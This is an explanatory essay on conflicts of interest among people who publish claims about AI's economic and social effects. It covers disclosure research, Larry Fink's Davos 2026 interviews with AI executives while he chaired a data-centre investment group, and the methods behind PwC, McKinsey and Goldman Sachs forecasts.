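# Conflicts of interest among the authors of public accounts of AI's effects on society

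## What a conflict of interest is and how disclosure is meant to work

Public accounts of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society include forecasts of economic growth, estimates of job losses, newspaper columns, policy papers and warnings of catastrophe. Ministers, executives and journalists rely on them, since few have the time or the data to work out the answers themselves. Many authors stand to gain if readers believe them. Some work for the companies that build AI, or own shares in them. Others depend on grants from those companies or from donors who want the companies restrained, and some have spent a career arguing that the technology is beneficial or dangerous. Such an author has a conflict of interest, which means having both a duty to inform readers accurately and another interest that could influence the work, whether or not it does.

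### Primary and secondary interests

The standard way of thinking about these conflicts comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who judge their drugs. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson based it on a distinction between primary and secondary interests in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A committee of the US National Academies later drew on his work in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defines a primary interest as whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional wants that might conflict with it, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. A conflict of interest is a situation that raises the risk of the secondary interest getting more weight than it should.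 For someone who writes about AI for the public, the primary interest is the reader's accurate understanding.

A person can have a conflict under this definition without having done anything wrong. Most secondary interests are respectable, and the committee regarded a conflict as a fact about a person's situation, not a judgment of the person. Bias is a slant in the work itself. A conflict may or may not cause bias, and authors without conflicts also produce plenty of biased work. Fraud is narrower than bias because it requires an intention to deceive.

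The National Academies committee argued that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives and that trying to do so is intrusive. This was its answer to people accused of a conflict, who often reply that money would never sway them. It answered their other common reply, that critics should judge the work and leave the funding alone, by pointing out that most people affected by a finding cannot check it, and that the few who can may finish only after the damage is done.

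Readers also seem to fear bias without dishonesty. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) gave economists and a sample of the US public short descriptions of research findings, then disclosed a randomly chosen conflict and asked how far it changed their trust. Trust in the economics papers fell by 28 per cent on average. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37 per cent, and a fee a hundred times larger cut it by only 44 per cent. If researchers simply sold their results, the size of the fee ought to matter more. The authors think a better explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people find the arguments for a welcome conclusion more convincing than they should. The survey measures readers' suspicions, which may be wrong.

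### The interests of people who write about AI

The most obvious secondary interest is pay, such as a salary from an AI company, a consulting contract or a speaking fee. The value of shares moves with what investors believe, so a persuasive article can itself enrich an author who owns them. Grants matter mostly because a researcher or a think tank (an organisation that researches and promotes policy, usually on donors' money) has a reason not to annoy a funder who may renew them. Access to data or computing power creates the same dependence without any payment that an author would think to declare. Future employment is harder to spot, because an academic or an official may only be hoping for a job at a company whose products they are assessing. Commitment to a cause, such as speeding up technical progress or stopping it, can also be a secondary interest.

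Access to data gets little attention as a source of conflict, but it worried the respondents in Barrios and colleagues' study a good deal. Trust fell by 20 per cent when the data were proprietary, by 27 per cent when the results also suited the company that supplied them, and by 52 per cent when the company kept a right to review the paper. It rose by 12 per cent when the company waived that right. This bears directly on AI, because the company that runs a chatbot holds the records of what people do with it.

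Commitment to a cause is hard to police as a conflict of interest, because opponents of the cause notice it more readily than allies do. In a 2025 lecture, John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford who studies bias in research, complained that a panel that had published Covid-19 guidelines in *Nature* came largely from groups campaigning to eliminate the virus, and that the paper disclosed about 1 per cent of its members' conflicts. He may be right about the disclosure, but he was also a party to the dispute. He had publicly challenged the case for lockdowns, and he equated the scientific value of the panel's approach with that of flat-earth belief.

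Most conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money. The National Academies committee defended this on practical grounds, arguing that money is easier to measure than ambition or conviction, though not necessarily more corrupting.

### How an interest shapes a text without a false sentence

A conflict of interest can affect research as early as the choice of question. Ioannidis described non-inferiority trials, which test whether a drug is no worse than a rival by more than a set margin. The sponsor's drug succeeded in 96.5 per cent of the largest head-to-head trials of this kind in a single year. The research may have been excellent, but the sponsors had picked comparisons and margins that made failure unlikely. Similarly, a software company that measures how many minutes its AI assistant saves on each email will get a true answer without having asked whether the emails were needed.

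The choice of assumptions gives an author even more room to influence the result. If an analyst of a large US health survey can choose whether to adjust for each of twenty factors, there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible analyses, or about a million. Ioannidis found that some 700,000 of them linked vitamin E to a lower risk of death and 300,000 to a higher one. Forecasts of AI's economic effects have the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the share of work that AI can do by the saving on that work and by the share of firms that will adopt it. Raising each of the three by a quarter would seem reasonable, but it would nearly double the answer (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95).

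Conflicts of interest can also affect framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first. Ioannidis reported that 31 per cent of 185 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) of antidepressants had anything negative about the drugs in the abstract, the summary that most readers stop at. Meta-analyses with an employee of the manufacturer among the authors were 22 times less likely to include a negative statement there. An article on AI that opens with national competition will leave readers wanting a different remedy from one that opens with lost jobs, even if both go on to give the same facts.

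Selective publication, which means releasing favourable findings and withholding others, is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose ten economists, all honest, estimate how much AI will add to yearly growth. Their estimates run from 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points in steps of 0.2, with an average of 1.1. The body that commissioned them publishes only the top three (1.6, 1.8 and 2.0), so readers see an average of 1.8, which is nearly two-thirds too high. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, an extra 1.1 points would make output about 11 per cent larger after a decade, while an extra 1.8 points would make it about 19 per cent larger.

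The experts also appear almost unanimous, because the published estimates span only 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the full set. A publisher who wanted to play down AI could use the same method to get an average of 0.4 by releasing only the three lowest estimates. A fact-checker would find no errors in any of the papers. If the publisher disclosed a stake in AI, readers could guess in which direction to correct the figure but not by how much, because that depends on seven papers they have never seen.

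### What disclosure rules demand

Disclosure means telling readers about a secondary interest where they will see it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways in which it ought to help. Readers who know of the conflict can discount what they read, and authors who expect that discount have a reason to avoid the conflict. Disclosure is also much more practical than a ban. According to *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023), the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* both tried refusing reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial ties, but both relaxed the policy because they struggled to find qualified authors without any. An editor looking for someone who has inside knowledge of the most capable AI models but has never been paid by their makers might have similar trouble.

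The demands on authors vary enormously with where they publish. Medical journals ask for a lot. Under the scheme in EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, from the European Association of Science Editors, authors list all support for the manuscript itself, including help with the writing, and then grants, royalties and consulting work from the previous 36 months. If in doubt, they should declare. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, holds that perceived conflicts matter as much as actual ones. (The National Academies committee disliked that contrast. Every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot inspect motives.)

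Securities analysts in the United States face stricter rules, which limit conflicts of interest as well as requiring disclosure. The history of analysts' recommendations explains why. In the early 1990s "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about six to one, and by the end of the decade the ratio was fifty to one. Cain adds in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on disclosure, that 11 of the 16 analysts following the energy company Enron still rated it a buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Many of the analysts' employers were seeking business from the companies under review. The brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, now requires analysts under its *Research Analyst Rules* to disclose investment banking ties and any shares that they or their firm hold in the company they are reviewing. Their employers must also keep research separate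 from investment banking in supervision, budgets and pay, and may not promise anyone a favourable report.

Whether conference speakers disclose conflicts of interest depends on the host. At the University of Chicago event where Ioannidis spoke, the moderator said who paid him and then reminded his guest to do the same. Disclosure was rare in machine learning conference papers from 2015 to 2019. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in three of more than ten thousand papers from those years. Newspapers set their own disclosure rules for outside contributors.

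### Whether readers discount enough

Cain argued that disclosure protects people only if readers can estimate how much the conflict has influenced the author, they correct for that influence, and the disclosure itself does no new harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

The experimenters recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. They used six jars, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it was worth between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested figure. They also recorded what they privately thought the jar was worth. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. In all three groups, estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned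 more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the guess was above the true value, and in one of those, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed this incentive.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
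| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, and that change was not statistically significant. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, while the advisers tended to earn more. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects a discount inflates the figure to make up for it. In moral licensing, the adviser feels less guilty about exaggerating because the listener has been warned.

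Disclosure did not make individual guesses more accurate. The average guess with disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the true average, but individual guesses were scattered more widely around the truth. However, advisers with no conflict tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value, and discounting it could make a guess worse. Cain acknowledged this problem and reports a second experiment, with 261 people, that used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants could judge better. Advice averaged about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,137 with a hidden one and $255,394 with a disclosed one. This time listeners did discount the advice significantly, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that they still earned less than listeners who were not told of the conflict.

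The evidence that readers discount research with disclosed conflicts comes mainly from medicine. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, 2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 US internists, of whom 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in the rigour of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research agency) or no one as the funder. Physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one (odds ratio 0.52). There is similar but weaker evidence from actual behaviour. Leuz and colleagues studied medical researchers who disclosed a conflict for the first time after journals tightened their policies, and found that citations to an earlier article by the same researcher fell by up to 7 per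 cent compared with those of similar researchers.

These findings contradict the coin-jar experiment less than they seem to. The harm in that experiment came from the extra exaggeration that followed disclosure, whereas Kesselheim's physicians read a fixed trial summary that nobody could rewrite more boldly on learning it would carry a funding line. The physicians also did not show that they knew how much to discount, since they marked down industry funding by about the same amount at every level of rigour. Yet when Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher for industry-sponsored observational studies than for other observational studies, while the difference was much smaller for randomised trials. A uniform discount is therefore probably too large for good trials and far too small for weak studies. Most public claims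 about AI's effects on society rest on forecasts, surveys and usage records, which leave an author the kind of latitude that a randomised trial removes.

Some readers do not noticeably discount a trial's findings when industry funding or a conflict of interest is disclosed. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. Confidence was 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale when the summary named both the funder and the authors' conflicts, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a modest one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, likewise found no link between disclosed industry funding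 and how credible the psychiatrists found a trial.

A difference in design may partly explain this. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that Kesselheim's physicians each read three summaries with three different funding lines. The French doctors read only one, so they had nothing to compare it with. A later experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore fits that explanation. People took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but gave it less weight when a second, unconflicted adviser also spoke. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the second adviser helped only if listeners knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was visibly slanted and both pieces of advice arrived together.

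## The World Economic Forum and its Davos meeting

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, best known for its conference every January in the Swiss town of Davos. Nearly 3,000 people attended in 2026. They included almost 65 heads of state and government and about 850 chief executives and company chairs, according to Lake (2026), in *Inside Davos’ pricey power club*. The heads of AI companies speak there to people who write laws and approve budgets. The Forum's own interests also matter, because it decides what its speakers must disclose.

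### Who pays and who decides

Companies support the Forum by becoming members or partners. In the year to June 2026 it had a record 973 partners, 5 per cent more than the year before. Lake puts a company's annual fee at between $75,000 and $758,000. Each delegate to Davos also needs a badge, which reportedly cost up to $35,000 in 2025. A company in the top tier that sent four executives at that price would pay about $900,000 before flights and hotels. Even if every partner paid the lowest fee, the Forum would collect about $73 million a year.

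The higher fees buy better access. Lake lists places on panels, invitations to closed round tables and small discussions with government officials. The Forum is open about much of this. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate* page promises one tier of companies "privileged access" to its networks and describes them as shaping the agenda. The World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures* lists "value delivery to partners" among the year's priorities and says staff training for the 2026 meeting reinforced a "partner-centric mindset". The Forum's official values also include independence and impartiality. Because partners can decline to renew, the Forum has a secondary interest in keeping them happy, which can affect its sessions even if no partner asks for a flattering one.

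A board of trustees formally controls the World Economic Forum. Its co-chairs are Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann. Alois Zwinggi manages the organisation as president. Internal teams vet partners for suitability, and the Forum's *Financial statements* include an assurance that dealings with trustees take place at arm's length. This assurance protects the Forum's money but does not cover a trustee's dealings with the companies whose heads he interviews.

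It is harder to establish who chooses the speakers. The best evidence is Semafor's *How Larry Fink (and Donald Trump) saved Davos* (2026), which credits Fink with persuading chief executives to appear on the main stage. In earlier years many had stayed in the hotels to do business. Fink also confirmed that he personally invited President Trump. Conference chairs normally recruit speakers, but Fink was in business with several of the people he interviewed.

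### Larry Fink's two roles

Fink became the Forum's interim co-chair in August 2025. His firm, BlackRock, is the world's largest asset manager, with $14 trillion of clients' money by his own figure. Fink also chairs the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group of investors that finances data centres and the energy to run them. BlackRock and its infrastructure arm launched the group in September 2024 with Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and state investment funds from Singapore and Kuwait joined later.

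In October 2025 a group of buyers led by BlackRock agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers. *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it was the Partnership's first deal. The purchase was completed in July 2026, according to ESG Dive, so it was still pending when Fink appeared on stage in January. A data centre's value depends on what customers will pay for computing power over many years, so its buyer has an interest in people expecting AI use to grow. Microsoft and xAI need data centres, and Nvidia sells the chips that go into them.

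### What the AI executives told him

Fink interviewed four heads of companies that make or sell AI.

| Guest | Company's link to the Partnership | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, 20 January | Microsoft, founding member | AI will raise growth everywhere if its use spreads; countries need cheap power and modern grids |
| Alex Karp, 20 January | Palantir, not among the reported members | AI will destroy humanities jobs but leave plenty of work for people with vocational training |
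| Jensen Huang, 21 January | Nvidia, founding member | The world needs trillions of dollars more in AI infrastructure; labour shortages are likelier than mass unemployment |
| Elon Musk, 22 January | xAI, joined after the launch | AI may be smarter than any human by the end of 2026; robots will outnumber people and bring abundance |

Nadella described AI as a new commodity measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads or writes. He claimed that economic growth in any country would depend on how many tokens it could get per dollar and per watt. He was cautious about whether AI was a bubble, saying it would look like one if people were talking only about technology firms, and that the benefits had to spread much more evenly. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) led with that condition. He also said that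 the price of tokens was halving every three months. At that rate it falls to a sixteenth in a year, and customers have to use sixteen times as many tokens for total spending on them to stay level. Anyone buying data centres is betting heavily on that growth in use, but Fink did not ask about it.

Huang called the construction of AI infrastructure the largest building programme in human history and expected it to create well-paid work for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. For other workers, he distinguished between the purpose of a job and its tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and studying scans is one of the tasks. He argued that AI has made that task much faster, so hospitals treat more patients, earn more and hire more radiologists. He made a similar argument about nurses and their paperwork.

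Huang rightly called these stories anecdotes, and they suited his case. The next day Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told another session that her organisation had gone from 200 translators to 50. The Forum itself published her remark in its live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026). Most of the translator posts went even though the job has a purpose as well as tasks. Georgieva expected AI to transform or eliminate 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in advanced economies within a couple of years, and when asked, she said the world was not ready.

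Huang had not mentioned a bubble when Fink told him, "So, what I'm hearing is we're far from an AI bubble," and then asked whether the world was investing enough. Huang replied that it was very hard to rent an Nvidia chip and that rents were rising even for chips two generations old. His answer is good evidence that computing power was scarce in January 2026, but much weaker evidence that customers will keep paying. Huang attributed the demand partly to the number of new AI companies, and he had already cited their record venture funding as a sign of health. If investors lost confidence in those companies, some of the demand for chips would disappear.

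Musk made the boldest predictions. He said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. He also said robots would eventually produce so much that people would run out of things to ask them for, but added that everyone needed to be very careful with both technologies. Fink finished by calling Musk a great friend and saying he shared Musk's optimism.

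Fink introduced Huang by noting that Nvidia's shareholders had earned a compound 37 per cent a year since 1999, and introduced Musk with a figure of 43 per cent for Tesla. Both times he asked what pension funds would have gained by investing at the start, and he called the Tesla figure an advertisement for Europeans to invest more. These are two of the most successful shares of their era, picked in hindsight, so they are a poor guide to the return on AI investments made in 2026. Fink then told Huang's audience that AI infrastructure would be a great investment for pension funds. He was chairing a group that was about to buy $40 billion of such infrastructure, and when announcing the deal he had called it an attractive opportunity for BlackRock's clients.

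### What the audience heard about the shared investment

Nobody named the Partnership or Aligned in the interviews with Nadella, Huang and Musk, though two of the guests alluded to joint business. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), Nadella refers to "the investments the two firms are doing around the world" and mentions that Microsoft and BlackRock are each other's clients. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Huang interview, Huang says while describing the building boom, "We get the opportunity to work on many projects together." A listener could guess from these remarks that the companies did business with each other, but could not have learned that interviewer and guest belonged to the same investment group, or that the group had a very large purchase pending.

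The session notes for the World Economic Forum's *Conversation with Elon Musk* (2026) list Musk as chief technology officer of xAI and Fink as head of BlackRock and interim co-chair of the Forum, but leave out Fink's post at the Partnership.

The Partnership had announced the deal three months earlier, the business press had covered it, and many people in the hall must have known. But the Forum also counted 32 million views of livestreamed sessions from the meeting, and most of those viewers probably did not follow data-centre acquisitions. One sentence would have been enough to inform them. Semafor's report on Fink's opening speech, for example, noted in brackets that BlackRock had aggressively backed AI data centres. The disclosure rules for American securities analysts do not cover a conference host who praises a company from the stage.

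Fink himself raised this kind of problem about a study by the AI company Anthropic, which had found that educated people used AI the most. He told Huang that the study might be biased because Anthropic had drawn on the use of its own model. His caution was reasonable, and it also applies to interviewers. When Fink and Huang appeared together again in August 2026, on CNBC (2026), they discussed a reported $500 billion push into AI infrastructure by Nvidia and Wall Street asset managers. Viewers of that interview could at least see that the two men were on the same side of the deal.

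### Warnings and disagreements at the same meeting

In his opening speech, Fink also warned that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, and asked what would happen if AI did to white-collar workers what globalisation had done to blue-collar workers. Rogelberg (2026) made this warning the headline of her article, *BlackRock’s billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism’s next big failure*. BlackRock is a large investor in infrastructure, so Fink was including his own company among those who gained.

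His remedy was to turn more people into owners of growth. This may well be good policy, since people who own no shares do not benefit when share prices rise, but it is also what BlackRock, as an asset manager, sells. A government worried about the same inequality could instead tax the gains or strengthen workers' bargaining power, but neither would bring BlackRock new clients.

Fink also pressed his guests on jobs, asking Nadella whether the "surplus" AI was going to create meant fewer workers. When Huang predicted labour shortages, Fink objected that AI was already replacing people in the United States, and that banks probably needed fewer analysts and law firms fewer staff. He asked both men whether poorer countries would miss out.

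Other executives in Davos disagreed about how AI would affect employment. Shontell (2026) collected their views in more than a dozen meetings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought software engineers would be obsolete in six to twelve months. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, thought the worry was far overblown and feared that pessimism would make the United States lose its race with China. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, said he had promised not to lay anyone off and was moving staff into new roles as AI took over parts of their work. An unnamed executive at a large technology company called AI a human "substitute" that would take over almost every job in turn. All four had a financial or career interest in AI, but they still made different forecasts about jobs.

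The advice given at Davos also varies. Huang urged every country to build its own AI infrastructure and train models on its own language and culture. Nadella told a European audience that the location of a data centre was the least important part of sovereignty, and that companies should worry more about controlling the models that hold their know-how. Nvidia sells chips to whoever builds a data centre, while Microsoft rents out computing from its own data centres around the world. Each man's advice suited his company, though he may also have believed it.

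The three guests with ties to the Partnership agreed that the world needed to build more infrastructure. Nadella wanted capital and better power grids, Huang wanted energy and land, and Musk named electricity as the main limit on the use of AI. They may be right. An American trade body for electrical manufacturers, which has its own interest, projects that the country's data centres will use 300 per cent more electricity in ten years. But Fink did not ask them what would happen to the infrastructure if demand fell short, and none of them raised the question. He was a fairly tough interviewer on jobs and inequality, so if his stake in data centres affected the meeting, it probably did so through the questions he left out.

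### A report on companies that make AI work

On the first day of the meeting, 19 January, the Forum and the consultancy Accenture published a report on companies that had achieved measurable gains from AI. Its examples came from more than 30 countries and 20 industries. In *WEF insists companies are making AI work*, Combs contrasts the report with a gloomier 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, which found that about 95 per cent of organisations had earned nothing from their AI investments. Critics attacked that study's methods.

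The Forum chose the companies because they had succeeded. Stephan Mergenthaler, one of its managing directors, said the "selected use cases" showed what was possible, and called the companies leaders whose path others could follow. A manager can find ideas in such a collection, but a minister cannot use it to judge how often companies benefit from AI, because fifty success stories don't show how many companies tried. This is a mild and openly declared form of selective publication, since nobody presented the cases as typical.

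The gains are uneven. Schneider Electric, a French company, reported energy savings of 5 to 15 per cent within two weeks, which would be impressive if they lasted, but two weeks is too short to tell. PepsiCo saved more than $100,000 a year through AI in its factories, which is very little for a company with annual sales of around $90 billion. Hyundai's result concerned the computing performance and power use of its robots, and improvements in these don't necessarily increase profits.

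Accenture earns fees by helping companies adopt AI. Its chief strategy officer, Manish Sharma, concluded that success required a company to organise its data and processes, which is work that consultants do. Readers could allow for this interest because Accenture's name was on the report. Many consultancies also publish forecasts of AI's effects on whole economies, which leave much more room for judgement.

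### The inquiry into Klaus Schwab

Fink's predecessor, Klaus Schwab, founded the Forum and led it for more than fifty years. He resigned abruptly in April 2025 after allegations of misconduct, and the trustees commissioned the Swiss law firm Homburger to investigate. One allegation, which bears directly on whether readers can trust the Forum's publications, was that Schwab had interfered with the *Global Competitiveness Report*, which ranked countries by how well their economies were set up to compete.

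In July 2025 the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* published leaked excerpts from Homburger's preliminary findings, which Bloomberg's *WEF Spat Heats Up as Schwab Denies Misconduct* summarised. In a 2017 email Schwab allegedly asked a colleague to hold back the report because India had scored poorly and he did not want to strain his relationship with its prime minister, Narendra Modi. He also allegedly advised against moving the United Kingdom up in the ranking, in case supporters of Brexit exploited the result. In 2022, according to the newspaper, he showed a draft to an official from a country that had slipped in the ranking and then advised against publishing it. The Forum did not publish that edition, citing uncertainty over the Covid-19 pandemic. The investigators also examined about 900,000 Swiss francs of expenses.

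Schwab said he could refute every accusation. He felt deceived because the investigators had told him he would be able to respond to a draft of their findings, and he had not yet seen one. In August 2025 the board closed the inquiry and announced that it had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by him. The Forum pays tribute to his vision in its latest annual report.

The public evidence therefore consists of newspaper excerpts from an unfinished document, and the body that commissioned the document later cleared the man it concerned. The excerpts also show little effect on the 2017 ranking, which the Forum published with India and the United Kingdom each down one place, to 40th and 8th. The alleged motive still matters because it had nothing to do with payment. The Forum depends on heads of government to attend its conference, so it had a reason not to embarrass them when it graded their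 economies.

According to Wikipedia's article *World Economic Forum*, José María Figueres resigned as the Forum's chief executive in 2004 over more than $900,000 in undeclared consultancy fees from the French telecommunications company Alcatel.

### Whether attending Davos changes minds

Companies evidently believe that going to Davos is worth the money, but they may be paying to meet customers. *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports the impressions of two participants who work there, James Landay and Vanessa Parli. They describe a more sober mood than in earlier years. Landay recalled that people used to hear they would be "toast" if they did not adopt AI quickly, but in 2026 they wanted to see returns. He heard less about replacing workers than about helping them, although one executive told an audience that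 he had to add about $40 billion to his business without adding any staff.

These are two people's impressions, and the meeting may not have caused any change in mood from one January to the next. Delegates had spent the year in between using AI, paying for it and reading about it. They also choose to attend, perhaps because they are already enthusiastic. A proper test would survey delegates before and after the meeting and compare any change in their views with any change among similar people who did not attend.

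Policy since January has not simply followed the wishes of the executives in Davos either. They called for more data centres and more power, but six months later New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, halted construction for a year on those using 50 megawatts or more while regulators decided how to address their effects on the environment and local communities.

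## Consultancy and bank forecasts of AI's economic effects

Consultancies and investment banks produce many of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects and publish them for free. Consultancies earn fees by helping companies adopt AI, while banks earn fees by raising money for the companies that build it and by advising clients on where to invest. Both therefore have a secondary interest in readers expecting large gains from AI.

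Consultancies already earn considerable sums from AI work. Accenture, which co-wrote the World Economic Forum's collection of AI success stories, reported $2.7 billion of revenue from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and related work in the year to August 2025, about 4 per cent of its total revenue of $69.7 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that about 40 per cent of McKinsey's revenue came from advice on AI and "related technology", which can include a lot of ordinary computing work.

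The firms are fairly open about using forecasts to win business. In *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), PwC describes its forecast as making "a clear and compelling case for AI investment and development" and explains that it uses the findings to help clients get ahead of their competitors. In 2026 Goldman Sachs put its economists' views on AI and jobs on a page where it invites readers to speak to one of its wealth advisers. These firms also have reasons to be accurate, since a bank's clients lose money on bad forecasts. But nobody can check a 2017 forecast for 2030 until thirteen years later, and the firm can use it to attract clients in the meantime.

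### PwC's $15.7 trillion

In 2017 PwC forecast that AI would make the world economy up to 14 per cent larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of up to $15.7 trillion that year. A few months later PwC published its method in a technical report, which is the source for most of what follows.

Nobody had data on companies' use of AI, so PwC based its estimate of AI's effect on productivity on figures for software, databases, computer hardware and machinery from 1997 to 2015. It estimated how productivity had changed with the stock of these assets per worker, and assumed that AI would have a similar effect. In China, for example, a 1 per cent larger stock per worker was associated with 0.94 per cent higher productivity, compared with 0.21 per cent in northern Europe.

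PwC used some of these estimates even though they were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It replaced the negative ones with zero, arguing that AI could not plausibly lower productivity and that the negative results were probably noise. But noise also makes some estimates too high, so correcting only the low ones raises the total. PwC also had no data on how many Chinese jobs could be automated, so it used South Korean data, although China accounted for 44 per cent of the global gain.

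PwC attributed 58 per cent of the $15.7 trillion, or $9.1 trillion, to people buying more because AI had improved what was on sale, and the rest to productivity. PwC and Fraunhofer, a research organisation, collected about 300 attractive uses of AI and scored them from 1 to 5 on how far they would personalise a product, improve it or save the customer time. PwC's economists then converted the scores into percentages for a model of the world economy. They found little research to guide them on product quality and relied on "expert judgement", which PwC called the least rigorous part of the exercise.

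In the model, better products raise profits, which attract new companies. Their competition lowers prices, so people can afford to buy more. Most of the consumer gain comes from this process rather than from the improvements themselves. The forecast depends heavily on it, since productivity gains alone come to about $6.6 trillion.

PwC tested three alternatives. The total fell to $11.2 trillion if the world took ten years longer to adopt AI, to $14.2 trillion if adoption started late and then accelerated, and to $15.2 trillion if better quality mattered 35 per cent less to consumers. PwC considered its estimates from the old equipment data robust, so it did not vary them. The total could easily fall below $11.2 trillion, the lowest of the three results, if AI affects productivity differently from earlier machines.

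Some of PwC's choices made its forecast smaller. It assumed that India, Africa and several other Asian markets would adopt no AI, and it left out technologies not yet conceived. PwC also warned that wars, financial crises or trade policy could hide AI's effect. The warning is sensible, but it means that world output in 2030 will not show whether PwC was right.

The technical report also summarises a rival estimate from 2016 by the consultancy Analysis Group and names Facebook as its funder. Analysis Group expected AI to add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years, or at most an average of $295 billion a year. Facebook had as much to gain from optimism about AI as PwC did, but the estimate it funded was far smaller than PwC's.

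### What "value" and "exposed" mean

McKinsey published its best-known figure in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Its report *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of value a year. McKinsey's consultants identified 63 uses, such as answering customers' questions or drafting computer code, and estimated what each would be worth if companies adopted it across the economy.

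McKinsey calculated "value" by adding up potential savings, counting any extra revenue as if it were a saving on the spending needed to produce it. This is not the same as economic growth. The total is what the 63 uses could be worth once companies had adopted them, so it depends on that adoption, and McKinsey gave no year by which the full amount would arrive. In the same report, it forecast that generative AI would raise productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year until 2040, depending on how quickly companies adopted it and what the affected workers did next. The list of 63 uses can help a company decide whether to buy an AI system, but a finance minister needs the growth forecast, in which the top of the range is six times the bottom.

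In March 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Its economists used databases of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. According to *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, the researcher Matuschak's notes on the report, the economists compared the activities in each job with a list of those they believed AI would automate. The estimate therefore depends on their judgement of what AI would be able to do.

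Goldman Sachs found that about two-thirds of American occupations were exposed to some degree, and that AI could replace between a quarter and a half of the work in those occupations. Its figure of 300 million exposed jobs adds up parts of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, they would count as one exposed job, even if all four kept their posts. The bank expected AI to complement most jobs rather than replace them. It also forecast a 7 per cent increase in global output, worth almost $7 trillion.

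Some journalists reported this accurately. RTTNews wrote that AI could "expose" 300 million jobs, and separately that it could replace 7 per cent of jobs in the United States. But Silicon Republic, in *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts*, wrote that the exposed jobs "could be lost". This made the forecast more frightening than the bank had intended, so the bank's interest in optimism does not explain the distortion.

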